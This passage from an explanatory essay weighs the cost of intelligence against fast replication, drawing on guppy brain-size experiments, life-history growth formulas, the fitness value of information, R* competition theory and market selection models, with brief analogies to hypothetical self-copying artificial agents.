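Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test showed better learning. They argued that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier or preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the training food was the only food available, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. Their evidence against a difference in hunger was weaker because it came from only 24 fish. In a later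 experiment, *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), the reward was a female at the end of a maze instead of food, and large-brained males learned the maze faster. But the advantage isn't general. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, the rewarded choice kept changing, and large-brained and small-brained fish didn't differ in how they learned.

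*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on whether larger brains help guppies survive. The researchers put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no clear difference to male survival. Large-brained males are also more colourful, which the researchers suspect made them easier to spot.

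Without a predator, a larger brain was a disadvantage for guppies. For *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in individual tanks with plenty of food. The small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average, and the large-brained fish lived 1,044.

We can roughly compare the burden and the benefit using the break-even condition $(1-c)(1+b) \geq 1$. If larger brains reduce the number of young by a fifth, then $c = 0.2$, and survival has to rise by 25% to make up for it. In the streams, survival rose by 15% for females and not at all for males, which was too little to offset the lost young. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because it combines two experiments, counts only first broods and covers 13 weeks with a single kind of predator. A longer or more dangerous life could reverse the result.

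These experiments show cause, because the researchers chose which animals bred and repeated the selection in separate populations, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But they selected strongly for one trait over a few generations, which gave the animals little time to evolve a less demanding way of supporting it. They also tested only small changes within one species. Leslie Aiello, the anthropologist who helped develop the idea of a trade-off between brain size and gut size, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

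### Why large-brained mammals multiply slowly

Larger-brained animals mature later and have fewer young, but they also live longer, which could in principle make up for it. Isler and Van Schaik (2008), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, compared species and found that longer life doesn't fully compensate. The maximum rate at which a population can grow falls as brain mass rises, and they report that body size doesn't explain the result.

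A standard formula shows why a longer life helps so little. Suppose a female first gives birth at age $\alpha$, last gives birth at age $\omega$, and has $b$ daughters a year in between. If no females die before age $\omega$, the growth rate $r$ is the number that satisfies

$$\sum_{a=\alpha}^{\omega} b\,e^{-ra} = 1$$

Each term counts the daughters born when the mother is aged $a$, and gives later daughters less weight because the population has grown in the meantime. An animal that has one daughter a year from age 2 to age 10 has a growth rate of about 0.48 a year, so its population doubles in a year and a half. A larger-brained relative that does everything at half speed has one daughter every two years from age 4 to age 20. Its growth rate is only about 0.22, and its population takes just over three years to double. Even if it could breed forever, the rate would rise only to 0.23, because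 by the time an old mother has another daughter, her first daughters have long had daughters of their own.

For the same reason, the guppies' shorter lives probably matter less to their growth rate than their smaller first broods.

A population that grows slowly also recovers slowly. If a drought kills 30% of a population every ten years, the survivors have to increase by at least 3.6% a year between droughts to make up the loss. Isler and Van Schaik argue that a species with a brain above a certain size, which they call the "gray ceiling", would recover too slowly to last. According to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, a 2026 paper on an extinct human relative, the limit they give for apes whose mothers raise their young alone is about 700 grams, just over half the weight of a modern human brain.

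Humans got past the limit largely because mothers have help. If fathers, grandmothers and others bring food, a mother can wean a child early and have the next one while the first is still dependent. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that humans have shorter gaps between births than chimpanzees, and that adult hunter-gatherers die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees. Human populations can therefore grow faster than chimpanzee populations, even though humans have much larger brains. Better food probably helped too. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* lists meat and cooking among the ways human ancestors may have met the energy needs of a growing brain.

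Help with raising young could also explain why there are "so many smart birds", as Isler and Van Schaik's title puts it. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports that about 90% of bird species raise their young in pairs or larger groups. Such help is uncommon among mammals.

A species that gets help raising its young can use it to raise more of them instead of brainier ones. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* argues that help and brain size aren't linked among primates. Marmosets and their relatives, the only primates besides humans that breed cooperatively, have more young than any other primate but fairly small brains. One possible explanation is that a brain needs a steady supply of food, and helpers may not provide it reliably. The University of Zurich reports that its researcher Sandra Heldstab and her colleagues found that only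 fathers' help is dependable enough in most mammals, with humans the exception.

Comparisons like these can't show cause, because large-brained species also differ from small-brained ones in diet, habitat and much else. A safe, stable habitat, for example, might favour both a large brain and slow growth and reproduction. The guppy experiments don't have this weakness, and they found an effect in the same direction. Neither kind of evidence gives an estimate of the overhead that would apply to an artificial agent.

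### Settling in a new place

Bird species with larger brains for their body size are more likely to establish themselves when people release them outside their native range. Daniel Sol and colleagues found this in 2005 by studying more than 600 releases, and Sol and others later found the same for mammals. If large brains only slowed growth and reproduction, large-brained species should do worse in these releases, because a small population in a new place has to grow quickly or die out.

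*Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles that people had moved around the world, also found that larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions. It attributes this to larger brains helping animals deal with new problems, such as unfamiliar food and predators. In Australasia, however, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is scarce and a large brain needs a lot of it. This fits the fly experiments, in which the burden of learning appeared when food was short.

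Kotrschal and colleagues cite another exception, a study of fishes that found no effect of brain size. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* also found that brain size did not predict which parrots now breed in the wild in the United States. The only clear predictor was how long ago people had introduced the species. Parrots all have large brains for birds, so the differences among them may be too small to matter.

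These studies also show only an association, because people don't choose at random which animals to release, or how many. The results are compatible with Isler and Van Schaik's, because a species can multiply slowly in good conditions and still be more likely to survive bad ones.

Which effect matters more depends on how much room there is to grow. Suppose large-brained species survive 60% of releases and small-brained ones 40%, and both grow at the rates in the example above. On average, the small-brained species would make up for their failed releases in about a year and a half. The larger brain has a lasting advantage only if growth soon stops, or if the habitat is so harsh that the small-brained animals can't survive there.

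### What any thinker would have to pay

All of these studies compare animals with brains, and their results don't extend to bacteria, because most of the difference in generation time between bacteria and humans has little to do with thinking. A bacterium can divide in 20 minutes, while humans take 20 years or more to produce the next generation, but oaks, which have no brains, also often take more than 20 years to produce their first acorns.

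Much of what slows growth and reproduction in large-brained animals is also specific to the way animals develop. A growing brain uses a lot of energy long before it becomes useful. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) argue in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that most young animals with large brains couldn't support that growth themselves, so their parents have to feed them. In mammals, the mother first turns much of that food into milk. A child then spends years learning what its parents already know, because genes don't carry memories. A machine could skip both the growth and the learning by copying a finished mind, including its memories.

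Brain weight is also partly an accident of evolution. Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023) consider these birds' mental abilities comparable to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Evolution therefore produced similar abilities in at least two kinds of brain, one at least 16 times as heavy as the other.

Energy use is harder to avoid. A human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit, which is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. A machine using 20 watts could therefore in principle erase nearly $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second, millions of times the number of signals that neurons in a human brain are usually thought to exchange in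 that time. A thinking machine that erases bits can't reduce its energy use to zero, but it could use far less than a brain.

An intelligent agent also has to gather information. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioral differences?* points out that this takes time, can expose an animal to predators and may produce wrong answers. Better engineering could make the search faster, but unless an agent can search and copy itself at the same time, searching still takes time away from copying.

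Finally, a mind takes up space, and an agent that puts one in every copy has to build it each time. Suppose thinking parts make up a share $m$ of an agent's mass, are as hard to build as the rest and do none of the building. If the agent would otherwise double in time $T$, it now doubles in

$$\frac{T}{1-m}$$

A brain that is 2% of the body adds 2% to the doubling time, while one that is half the body doubles it. The same brain is therefore a much greater burden on a small body. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, roughly a billion times as much as a bacterium. If a single bacterium-sized builder could make its own weight every 20 minutes, it would need about 38,000 years to make one such brain. A mouse-sized builder working at the same rate for its weight would need less than a second.

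A fast-copying planner therefore can't be as small as the simplest replicators, unless many small bodies share one mind. For software, the body is mostly memory and processors, and a larger AI model takes longer to copy. A larger agent needn't be slow, but it has to carry food and building materials to every part of its body and get rid of heat, while a bacterium can rely on the surrounding water for both.

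## When prediction repays its cost

How much intelligence can speed up an agent's growth depends on how hard its environment is to predict and how well a replicator can grow without predicting it.

### Wet years and dry years

In a hypothetical species, each generation meets wet or dry weather with equal probability. Each parent has four offspring, and each offspring is built for one kind of weather and dies in the other. A lineage whose offspring are all built for wet weather quadruples in each wet generation but dies out in the first dry one. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 1 in 1,024.

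*Bet-hedging*, producing a fixed mix of types without sensing which will suit the weather, is safer. If a bet-hedger has two offspring of each type, two always survive, so its lineage doubles every generation. No other mix does better in the long run. If 80% of the offspring are wet types, for example, the lineage grows 3.2-fold in wet generations but shrinks to 0.8 of its size in dry ones, so it averages 1.6-fold growth per generation in the long run.

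A perfect predictor builds all four offspring for the coming weather, so its population quadruples each generation. It wins easily if its generations are as short as the bet-hedger's. If they take twice as long, the two tie, because the bet-hedger doubles twice in that time. Any further overhead then makes the predictor lose. For example, if thinking uses up a tenth of its offspring, it keeps 3.6 per parent and grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.6} \approx 1.90$ per unit of time, while the bet-hedger grows by a factor of 2. After 100 units of time, the bet-hedger outnumbers it by nearly 200 to 1.

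More generally, suppose the predictor loses a share $c$ of its offspring and its generations take $k$ times as long. It grows faster than the bet-hedger only if

$$k < \log_2\big(4(1-c)\big) = 2 + \log_2(1-c)$$

If the overhead of prediction reduces the agent's offspring by a tenth, its generations can take up to 1.85 times as long as the simpler replicator's before it starts to fall behind. If the reduction is a fifth, about the drop in first-brood size among the large-brained guppies, the limit is 1.68 times.

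These limits also depend on the weather. If nine generations in ten are wet, a bet-hedger does best with 90% wet types and grows about 2.9-fold per generation, so even a perfect forecast would increase that growth factor by only 38%. But if there are eight equally likely kinds of weather, and each kills every type except one, the bet-hedger averages half a surviving offspring per parent and dies out, while a perfect predictor still quadruples each generation. Breeding more often only makes the bet-hedger die out sooner.

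### Sensing or switching at random

Real conditions often last for many generations before changing. Some bacteria cope by switching between types at random. A few *E. coli* cells, for example, spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which they can survive antibiotics. Other bacteria carry sensors and switch when conditions change. A sensor uses resources all the time but only helps when conditions change, so long stable periods favour random switching.

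Biologists have worked out roughly where the balance lies. Suppose the right type grows faster than the wrong one by $\Delta$ per hour, and conditions last $\tau$ hours on average. A random switcher then does best if each cell switches about once every $\tau$ hours. It loses growth in two ways:

- While conditions are stable, some cells keep switching to the wrong type. Over $\tau$ hours, this leaves the population smaller by a factor of about $e$, or 2.7.
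- After a change, the right type is rare and takes time to take over. This leaves the population smaller by a further factor of about $\Delta\tau/2$.

A sensor that works instantly avoids both losses. If carrying it slows growth by $a$ per hour, it is worth having when

$$a\tau < 1 + \ln\frac{\Delta\tau}{2}$$

A bacterium might double about every 42 minutes (a growth rate of 1 per hour) when it is the right type for its conditions, and not grow at all when it is the wrong type. If conditions last 100 hours, a sensor is worth having if it slows growth by less than about 5%. If they last 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.7%. A sensor that slows growth by 10% is worth having only if conditions change at least every 40 hours or so.

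A sensor is worth less if it responds slowly, and more if many different conditions could come next, because a random switcher then has to spread its cells across more types. The formula assumes that conditions last long enough for the population to settle between changes, so it doesn't apply when they change every generation.

### A limit on what a forecast is worth

Most forecasts are sometimes wrong. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, proved a limit on how much growth a cue can add. They measure uncertainty about the environment $E$ by its *entropy*,

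$$H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$$

where $p(e)$ is the probability of state $e$. Two equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have an entropy of 3 bits. The *mutual information* between a cue $C$ and the environment is the average amount by which seeing the cue reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(E;C) = H(E) - H(E|C)$$

If $G$ is the long-run growth rate in doublings per generation, the limit is

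$$G_{\text{with cue}} - G_{\text{without cue}} \leq I(E;C)$$

So one bit can add at most one doubling per generation, which is what the perfect predictor gains in the wet-and-dry example. A forecast that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19 bits. The best strategy is then to build three offspring for the forecast weather and one for the other kind. The lineage triples when the forecast is right and stays the same size when it is wrong, so it grows an average of 2.28-fold per generation over many generations. That is 14% more than bet-hedging achieves, and it is the most that 0.19 bits can add. The forecaster therefore outgrows the bet-hedger only if its generations are less than 19% longer.

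Bergstrom and Lachmann's earlier paper, also titled *The fitness value of information*, gives a short proof for perfect forecasts. An uninformed lineage can use all of the informed lineage's responses at once, each in proportion to how often it is needed. In the wet-and-dry example, half of the uninformed lineage's offspring always match what the informed lineage is doing, so the informed lineage can't gain more than a factor of two per generation. This is a kind of strategy stealing, except that here the simple replicator does the copying.

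A forecast is often worth less than the limit. In one example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the right type of organism leaves five offspring in one state of the environment and three in the other, while the wrong type still leaves one in either state. If the states are equally likely, a perfect forecast provides one bit but increases growth per generation by only 56%. If the first state occurs 90% of the time, an organism without a forecast does best by always choosing the type suited to that state, and a perfect forecast increases growth by only 12%. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that a cue adds nothing if it never changes what the organism does.

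The limit assumes that all members of a population face the same conditions and receive the same cue. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, showed that a population can exceed the limit if its members sense the environment separately. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found that an individually sensed signal is always worth more, on average, than its mutual information, because selection favours whichever individuals happened to get a better signal.

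In the wet-and-dry example, suppose each offspring has its own crude sensor that is right 75% of the time, and that the sensors err independently. If every offspring follows its own sensor, about three in four match the weather, and a large population triples each generation. A single shared forecast of the same accuracy gave only 2.28-fold growth. To beat the population with independent sensors, a perfect predictor's generations could take at most 26% longer than that population's, even if its thinking had no other overhead. A planner's toughest rival may therefore be a large population of simple replicators with simple, unreliable sensors, rather than a bet-hedger that senses nothing.

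These results are mathematical, and experiments have lagged behind them. The review *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) says that an organism gains less in practice because obtaining information takes time and resources, and the organism may not be able to use all of it. It adds that nobody had yet shown whether real bacteria can reach the theoretical maximum. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests that researchers could study the question by adapting chemostats, vessels that keep microbes growing under controlled conditions.

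### Changing the weather instead of predicting it

The limit also assumes that organisms can't affect the environment. Bergstrom and Lachmann state this assumption explicitly, and Rivoire and Leibler treat the environment as independent of what the population does. But an intelligent agent may be able to change its environment. If the organism in the example could irrigate its land in dry years, it could build only wet types and quadruple every generation without forecasting. By farming, it might also raise more than four offspring per parent. The limit on cues doesn't cover these gains, because it compares growth with and without a cue while everything else stays the same.

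But improving the environment can help the replicator too. Suppose the agent irrigates land that it shares with the bet-hedger. Bet-hedgers that produce more wet types now grow faster, so selection gradually leaves only wet types. They then quadruple every generation, just as the agent does, without using any resources on irrigation or thinking. The agent has removed the uncertainty that made its intelligence useful. To stay ahead, it would have to keep the water to itself, for example by fencing off the land, which would add overhead.

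Controlling the environment can also require information. The "law of requisite variety", an old result from the study of control systems that Rivoire and Leibler mention, limits the value of information for control to the mutual information between a disturbance and the controller's measurement of it. An agent that waters its fields only when they are dry has to monitor them, while one that builds a reservoir and keeps the fields wet all year needs less information but probably more water.

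### Agents that guess bits

Seoane and Solé, whose model showed that looking for patterns doesn't help when there are none, also studied environments that do have patterns.

In their model, an environment is a string of $m$ random bits, each either 0 or 1. An *$n$-guesser* starts at a random place in the string and tries to guess $n$ bits in a row. Each guess uses up $c$ units of resources, and each correct guess brings in $r$. If the guesser is right a share $p$ of the time, it gains on average only if $pr > c$, so it survives when

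$$p > \frac{c}{r}$$

If $c/r$ is below one half, even random guessing is enough to survive. Above one half, a guesser has to find a pattern.

A short string of random bits can contain patterns because it has room for only some of the possible sequences. A 20-bit string, for example, can contain at most 20 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences. A guesser that has information about which sequences occur can often predict what comes next from the first few bits. Each guesser in the model starts with the most common bit, continues with the bit that most often follows, and starts its sequence again after a mistake. Seoane and Solé gave the guessers this information from the start, so the model tests the benefit of being able to predict but doesn't address how an agent could acquire that ability.

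A 1-guesser always guesses the more common bit. On average, it is right 69% of the time in a 5-bit string and 54% in a 100-bit string. If $c/r$ is 0.6, it can survive in strings of up to 15 bits. Guessers that use longer sequences lose accuracy more slowly as strings get longer. Seoane and Solé therefore conclude that whenever $c/r$ is above one half, there are environments where complex guessers survive and simple ones don't. As in the example with eight kinds of weather, copying quickly doesn't save the simple ones, because they can't support themselves there.

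So far in the model, every guesser uses the same amount of its reserves per guess, and a larger mind uses nothing extra. To see how complexity affects competition, Seoane and Solé simulated 100 places, all with strings of the same length, and put guessers of one to four bits in some of them at random. A guesser died if it ran out of reserves. An $n$-guesser started with reserves proportional to $n$ and had to double them before it could make a copy. It then shared its reserves with the copy, which took over another randomly chosen place. Guessers of every length made the same number of guesses on average.

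After 10,000 rounds, simple guessers had taken over the simple environments, and more complex guessers did better in more complex ones. In the most complex environments, most places were empty. Several kinds of guesser sometimes shared an environment, though Seoane and Solé couldn't be sure the competition had finished.

The complex guessers lost in simple environments even though they guessed more accurately. A 4-guesser has to gather four times as much as a 1-guesser before it can copy itself, so it needs four times the average gain per guess to multiply as fast. When $c/r$ is 0.6 and the string has 5 bits, the 1-guesser's accuracy is about 9 percentage points above what it needs to survive, so a 4-guesser would have to be right 95% of the time to keep up. In a 15-bit string, the 1-guesser's margin is only about half a percentage point, so a 4-guesser needs to be right only 62% of the time.

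Eliassen (2009) gives an example of a similar pattern in two related species of wasp that lay their eggs in other insects. Both species search in a fixed way when their hosts are evenly spread. One of them also attacks a host that lives in clusters, and when searching for that host it adjusts its search according to how many it has recently found. Finding a host suggests that others are nearby when hosts live in clusters, but is little help in locating the next one when they are evenly spread.

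Very simple environments can also run out of resources. In another version of the model, a correctly guessed bit stops providing a reward for a while. If $c/r$ is 0.575 and each correct guess fully exhausts a bit, the formula from Seoane and Solé implies that a 1-guesser can survive in a 5-bit string, but not in a 3-bit or 25-bit one. It uses up the shortest string too quickly and can't predict the longest well enough. Seoane and Solé suggest that such shortages could push life towards more complex environments. They left more elaborate ways of reshaping an environment for later work, so the model doesn't cover, for example, a guesser that can write its own string.

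### Learners that copy more slowly

An agent that arrives somewhere new may have to learn what works there. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated competition between three kinds of agent, named after three historical theorists of evolution:

- *Darwinian* agents never learn. Their offspring inherit their traits, with occasional copying errors.
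- *Baldwinian* agents learn during their lives but don't pass on what they learn.
- *Lamarckian* agents learn and pass on what they have learned, as a program can when it copies its memory.

Each agent has ten bits that affect how well it gathers resources. At each time step, it gains resources equal to the share of those bits that match the environment. Once it has stored enough, it copies itself and gives the copy half of its store. The copy replaces a random agent. A learner sometimes flips one of its own bits, which uses up some resources, and flips the bit back if it then gains less per step. Learners also have a second set of bits that controls how often they try this.

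In one set of contests, Thomsen and Rasmussen started with 100 agents of each kind in an environment that never changed. Baldwinian agents needed 1.3 to 2.3 times as many resources as Darwinian agents to copy themselves, and Lamarckian agents needed that same multiple of the Baldwinian amount. Each attempt to learn used between 0.01 and 1 unit of resources, while a perfectly matched agent gathered 1 unit per step. Lamarckian agents won most contests when the multiple was below 1.8. Above that, Baldwinian agents often won if each attempt to learn used less than 0.5 units. Darwinian agents won when the learners needed a lot of resources both to learn and to copy themselves.

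At a multiple of 1.8, a Lamarckian agent needs about 3.2 times as many resources as a Darwinian one to copy itself. It can probably overcome this partly because of the starting conditions. On average only 1% of the agents' bits match at first, so roughly nine in ten agents have no matching bits and no income. A Lamarckian agent can learn to match bits by itself, but a Darwinian lineage has to wait for a copying error that happens to produce a match. Lamarckian agents also copy themselves perfectly in the simulation, while Darwinian agents have a 1% error rate.

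The result might well differ if the Darwinian agents started out well adapted. With all ten bits right, a Darwinian agent that copies itself at 10 units can do so every 5 steps, while a Lamarckian agent that needs 3.2 times as much takes about 16. Learning is also wasteful once an agent has nothing left to learn. In a population of only Lamarckian agents, those that had stopped learning took over after about 500 steps.

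Thomsen and Rasmussen also tested each kind of agent alone in an environment they scrambled every 100 steps. They made copying slower for all three kinds, so agents had little time to reproduce between changes. On average, Lamarckian agents matched 67% of the environment's bits, Baldwinian agents 60% and Darwinian agents 52%. Random bits would match 50%, so the Darwinian agents, which inherit but don't learn, did barely better than chance.

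The learners' advantage was less reliable when all three kinds competed in changing environments. Lamarckian agents dominated when every kind needed the same resources to copy itself. Once learners needed at least 1.2 times as many resources to copy themselves as Darwinian agents did, Darwinian and Baldwinian agents dominated in environments that changed often and drastically. The resources used in learning mostly determined which of the two won. When learners needed many resources both to learn and to copy themselves, Darwinian agents dominated in changing environments, but Lamarckian agents still often won where the environment changed little or not at all.

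This contradicted the expectation that Lamarckian agents would do best in changing environments, probably because they could test only one bit per step, so a drastic change made much of their knowledge useless before they could benefit from it. A bacterium's sensor is useful only if conditions change often enough, but a slow learner also needs conditions to stay the same long enough for it to use what it has learned.

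These boundaries aren't precise, because Thomsen and Rasmussen mostly ran one simulation for each combination of settings, and chance can decide close contests. They also warn that a different way of learning would give different results. Their learners only try random changes and keep the ones that help, without planning ahead. A planner that could work out all ten bits from a few observations could cope with faster changes, but it might also need more resources to copy itself.

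## Speed against efficiency in competition for one resource

In the example of wet and dry years, the weather determined whether offspring survived, regardless of how many rivals ate the same food. Real populations deplete their food as they grow, which slows growth for every type. The type that copies itself fastest when food is plentiful may therefore not be the one that lasts.

### The least food a type can live on

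Ecologists often assume that a microbe grows faster as food becomes more plentiful, up to some maximum. If the concentration of food is $R$, the growth rate is

$$\frac{mR}{K+R}$$

Here $m$ is the maximum growth rate, and $K$, the *half-saturation constant*, is the concentration at which the microbe grows at half that rate. A low $K$ means that it does well on scarce food. If the population also loses members at a rate $D$, through death or because a current washes them away, it holds steady when growth equals loss. This happens at a food level of

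$$R^* = \frac{KD}{m-D}$$

The population grows and reduces the food when the food level is above $R^*$, and it shrinks and lets the food recover when the level is below $R^*$. A type living alone therefore eventually keeps the food at its own $R^*$.

The ecologist David Tilman (1980) used models of this kind to study competition, and used ideas from microeconomics to classify resources and the organisms that consume them. This work led to the rule that the species with the lowest $R^*$ excludes all the others (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008, *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*).

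Suppose type A has $m = 1.0$ per hour and $K = 10$, while type B has $m = 0.5$ and $K = 1$. With unlimited food, A grows twice as fast. But at a loss rate of 0.25 per hour, A needs a food level of 3.3 to maintain its numbers, and B needs only 1.0. If A is established first and a few B cells arrive, B can double about every five hours at the food level A leaves. B then brings the food down to 1.0, and at that level A's population halves about every four and a half hours.

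At a loss rate of 0.45 the result reverses, because A now needs less food than B (8.2 against 9.0). B is losing members almost as fast as it could replace them at its maximum growth rate. The result switches at a loss rate of about 0.44, and near that rate the loser disappears slowly. At 0.45, B would take six and a half days to halve on the food that A leaves.

The textbook chapter *Competition* writes the rule as $K/(R_0-1)$, where $R_0 = m/D$ is the number of offspring an average individual would have in its lifetime if food were unlimited. A type that copies half as fast but lives twice as long has the same $R_0$, so its slower copying does it no harm. An agent that uses its intelligence to stay alive longer can therefore make up for slow copying.

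### Tests in the laboratory

In 1980 the biologists Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested this theory on bacteria that couldn't make their own tryptophan, an amino acid. They measured how each strain grew alone, predicted the winner, and then grew two strains together in a chemostat, where fresh liquid flows in and old liquid carries cells out at a rate the experimenter chooses. *E. coli* displaced a species of *Pseudomonas* that had a slightly higher maximum growth rate, because *E. coli* could grow on much less tryptophan. They then paired two strains of *E. coli* that did about equally well on scarce tryptophan, and the one with the higher maximum growth rate won. When Hansen and Hubbell slowed that strain with a drug until the two had nearly the same $R^*$, both persisted.

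Another test used two algae that need silicate, *Asterionella* and *Synedra*. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports that *Asterionella* displaced *Synedra* below 20°C and lost to it above 20°C, as predicted from measurements of each species' growth.

The theory did less well in experiments by Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues, in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition between the Cyanobacterium* *Microcystis novacekii* and a green alga. The formula for $R^*$ doesn't include the richness of the supply, so the loss rate at which the winner changes shouldn't depend on this richness, but in their data it did. According to Ju and DeAngelis, almost all the evidence for the rule comes from microbes, so nobody has tested it on a contest between a planner and a bacterium.

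The rule also depends on food arriving steadily. The RNA that shrank in a test tube never ran short of building blocks because the experimenters kept moving it to fresh tubes, so only its copying speed mattered. An environment where food alternates between plentiful and scarce can likewise favour a fast type that would lose if food arrived slowly and steadily.

### What thinking does to the break-even point

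Suppose an optimizer has type B's body but uses a tenth of its intake for thinking. Its maximum growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and at a loss rate of 0.25 its $R^*$ rises from 1.0 to 1.25. If the thinking brought no benefit, ordinary B cells would eliminate the optimizer. This is harsher than the earlier case of two investors, where the one that spent some of its income kept growing and lost only its share of the total.

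To win, the optimizer would have to find scarce food more efficiently, cutting its $K$ by more than a fifth. At a loss rate of 0.05, a cut of 11% would be enough, but at 0.40 it would need to cut $K$ by half. The same overhead is therefore easier to offset in safe surroundings, where the agent uses little of its intake to replace what it loses.

An optimizer could also win by killing its rival's cells. Suppose it has A's body and no overhead, and the loss rate is 0.25, at which B would normally win. If the optimizer kills enough B cells to raise B's loss rate to just over 0.38, B can no longer survive on the food the optimizer leaves. The optimizer doesn't have to kill every B cell, provided it can keep up the killing and doesn't use so much food doing so that its own $R^*$ rises.

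### Fast and wasteful

The formula for $R^*$ also doesn't include *yield*, the amount of growth a type gets from each unit of food, so a type that wastes most of its food can win if it eats fast enough.

Cells face this tradeoff when they make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Fermenting one molecule of glucose produces 2 ATP, while breaking it down fully with oxygen produces about 30, but fermentation can be faster. *Evolutionary Consequences of Tradeoffs between Yield and Rate of ATP Production* traces part of the conflict to thermodynamics. A reaction must release some energy to run forward, so the energy a cell captures no longer drives the reaction. In the simplest model, a cell that captures a share $y$ of the energy makes ATP at a rate proportional to $y(1-y)$. The rate is highest when the cell captures half, and a cell that captures 90% makes ATP 36% as fast.

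Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) point out in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* that this trade-off can create a dilemma when cells share their food. A frugal cell leaves more food in the water, but its wasteful neighbours can eat what it saves. The paper's model has two populations living on one resource, with the second arriving later in very small numbers.

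Such a takeover can greatly reduce the total mass of cells. Suppose a frugal type turns 60% of its food into new cells and has a maximum growth rate of 0.6, while a wasteful type turns only 20% into cells but eats five times as fast, for a maximum growth rate of 1.0. Both have $K = 10$ and a loss rate of 0.25, and the incoming food has a concentration of 100. The wasteful type wins because its $R^*$ is 3.3, compared with 7.1 for the frugal type. The frugal population had a mass of about 56 units, but the wasteful population that replaces it has a mass of only about 19, because 80% of the food it eats doesn't become cells.

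Pfeiffer and colleagues call slow, efficient use of food a form of cooperation, and found that it can evolve where space separates the competitors. A simple example has many small ponds, each with 100 units of food. One or two cells, each weighing 0.01 units, settle in each pond and multiply until the food is gone. All the cells then mix and settle new ponds. A frugal cell that has a pond to itself leaves 60 units of descendants, and a wasteful one leaves 20. In a pond they share, the wasteful cell leaves 19.7 units and the frugal one less than 1. A rare frugal type can spread if each settling cell has more than about an 18% chance of being alone. The cells don't need to recognise each other or remember anything.

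Frugal cells spread faster only if all cells have to wait for the same mixing. A wasteful cell uses up its pond in about 7.6 hours, while a frugal cell takes 14.5. If cells could leave for fresh ponds as soon as they finished, and fresh ponds never ran out, the wasteful type would spread faster. For the same reason, waste can be an advantage in a race for unclaimed territory.

An efficient optimizer that shares its food with a fast replicator has the same problem as the frugal cell. Knowing that they are wasting the supply doesn't help, because the replicator won't slow down. But the optimizer can build walls around its food, while the frugal cells could only find them by luck. If guarding a store uses less food than the optimizer saves by eating slowly, efficiency becomes an advantage. Otherwise the optimizer may have to waste food too, which is another case where strategy stealing could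 destroy something the agent wants to keep.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists have asked a similar question about businesses and investors. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses which fail to maximise profit tend to lose resources, so the survivors behave as if they had correctly calculated how to maximise it. A version of this argument, the *market selection hypothesis*, is that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs.

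Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined when this is true. Traders in their model consume some of their wealth in each period and invest the rest. The market is *complete* if they can trade on every possible outcome, so that anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it. If the market is complete and total consumption stays within fixed limits, a trader's long-run survival depends only on beliefs and patience. A *discount factor* $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A trader with $\beta = 0.99$ values consumption in the next period 99% as much as consumption now.

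Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two into a survival index. If $p_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $q_s$ is the probability that the trader believes, the index is

$$\ln\beta - \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

The sum is the error in a trader's beliefs, and it is zero only when those beliefs are exactly right. Consumption shrinks towards zero for any trader whose index is below the highest in the market.

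A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has an error of about 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, this trader's index is $-0.010 - 0.020 = -0.030$. A second trader who knows the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of $-0.041$, and so vanishes despite having correct beliefs. If both have logarithmic utility, the first consumes 1% of their wealth per period and the second 4%. Starting with equal wealth, the first trader is typically about three times as rich as the second after 100 periods and about 180 times as rich after 500.

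Impatience has much the same effect as spending part of one's income on a goal, as the spender did in the earlier reinvestment calculation. The error of belief also has a parallel in biology. In the wet-and-dry example, a lineage that built 80% of its offspring for wet years grew 1.6-fold per generation when it could have doubled. The natural logarithm of 2/1.6, about 0.22, equals the error of someone who believes that 80% of years are wet when only half are.

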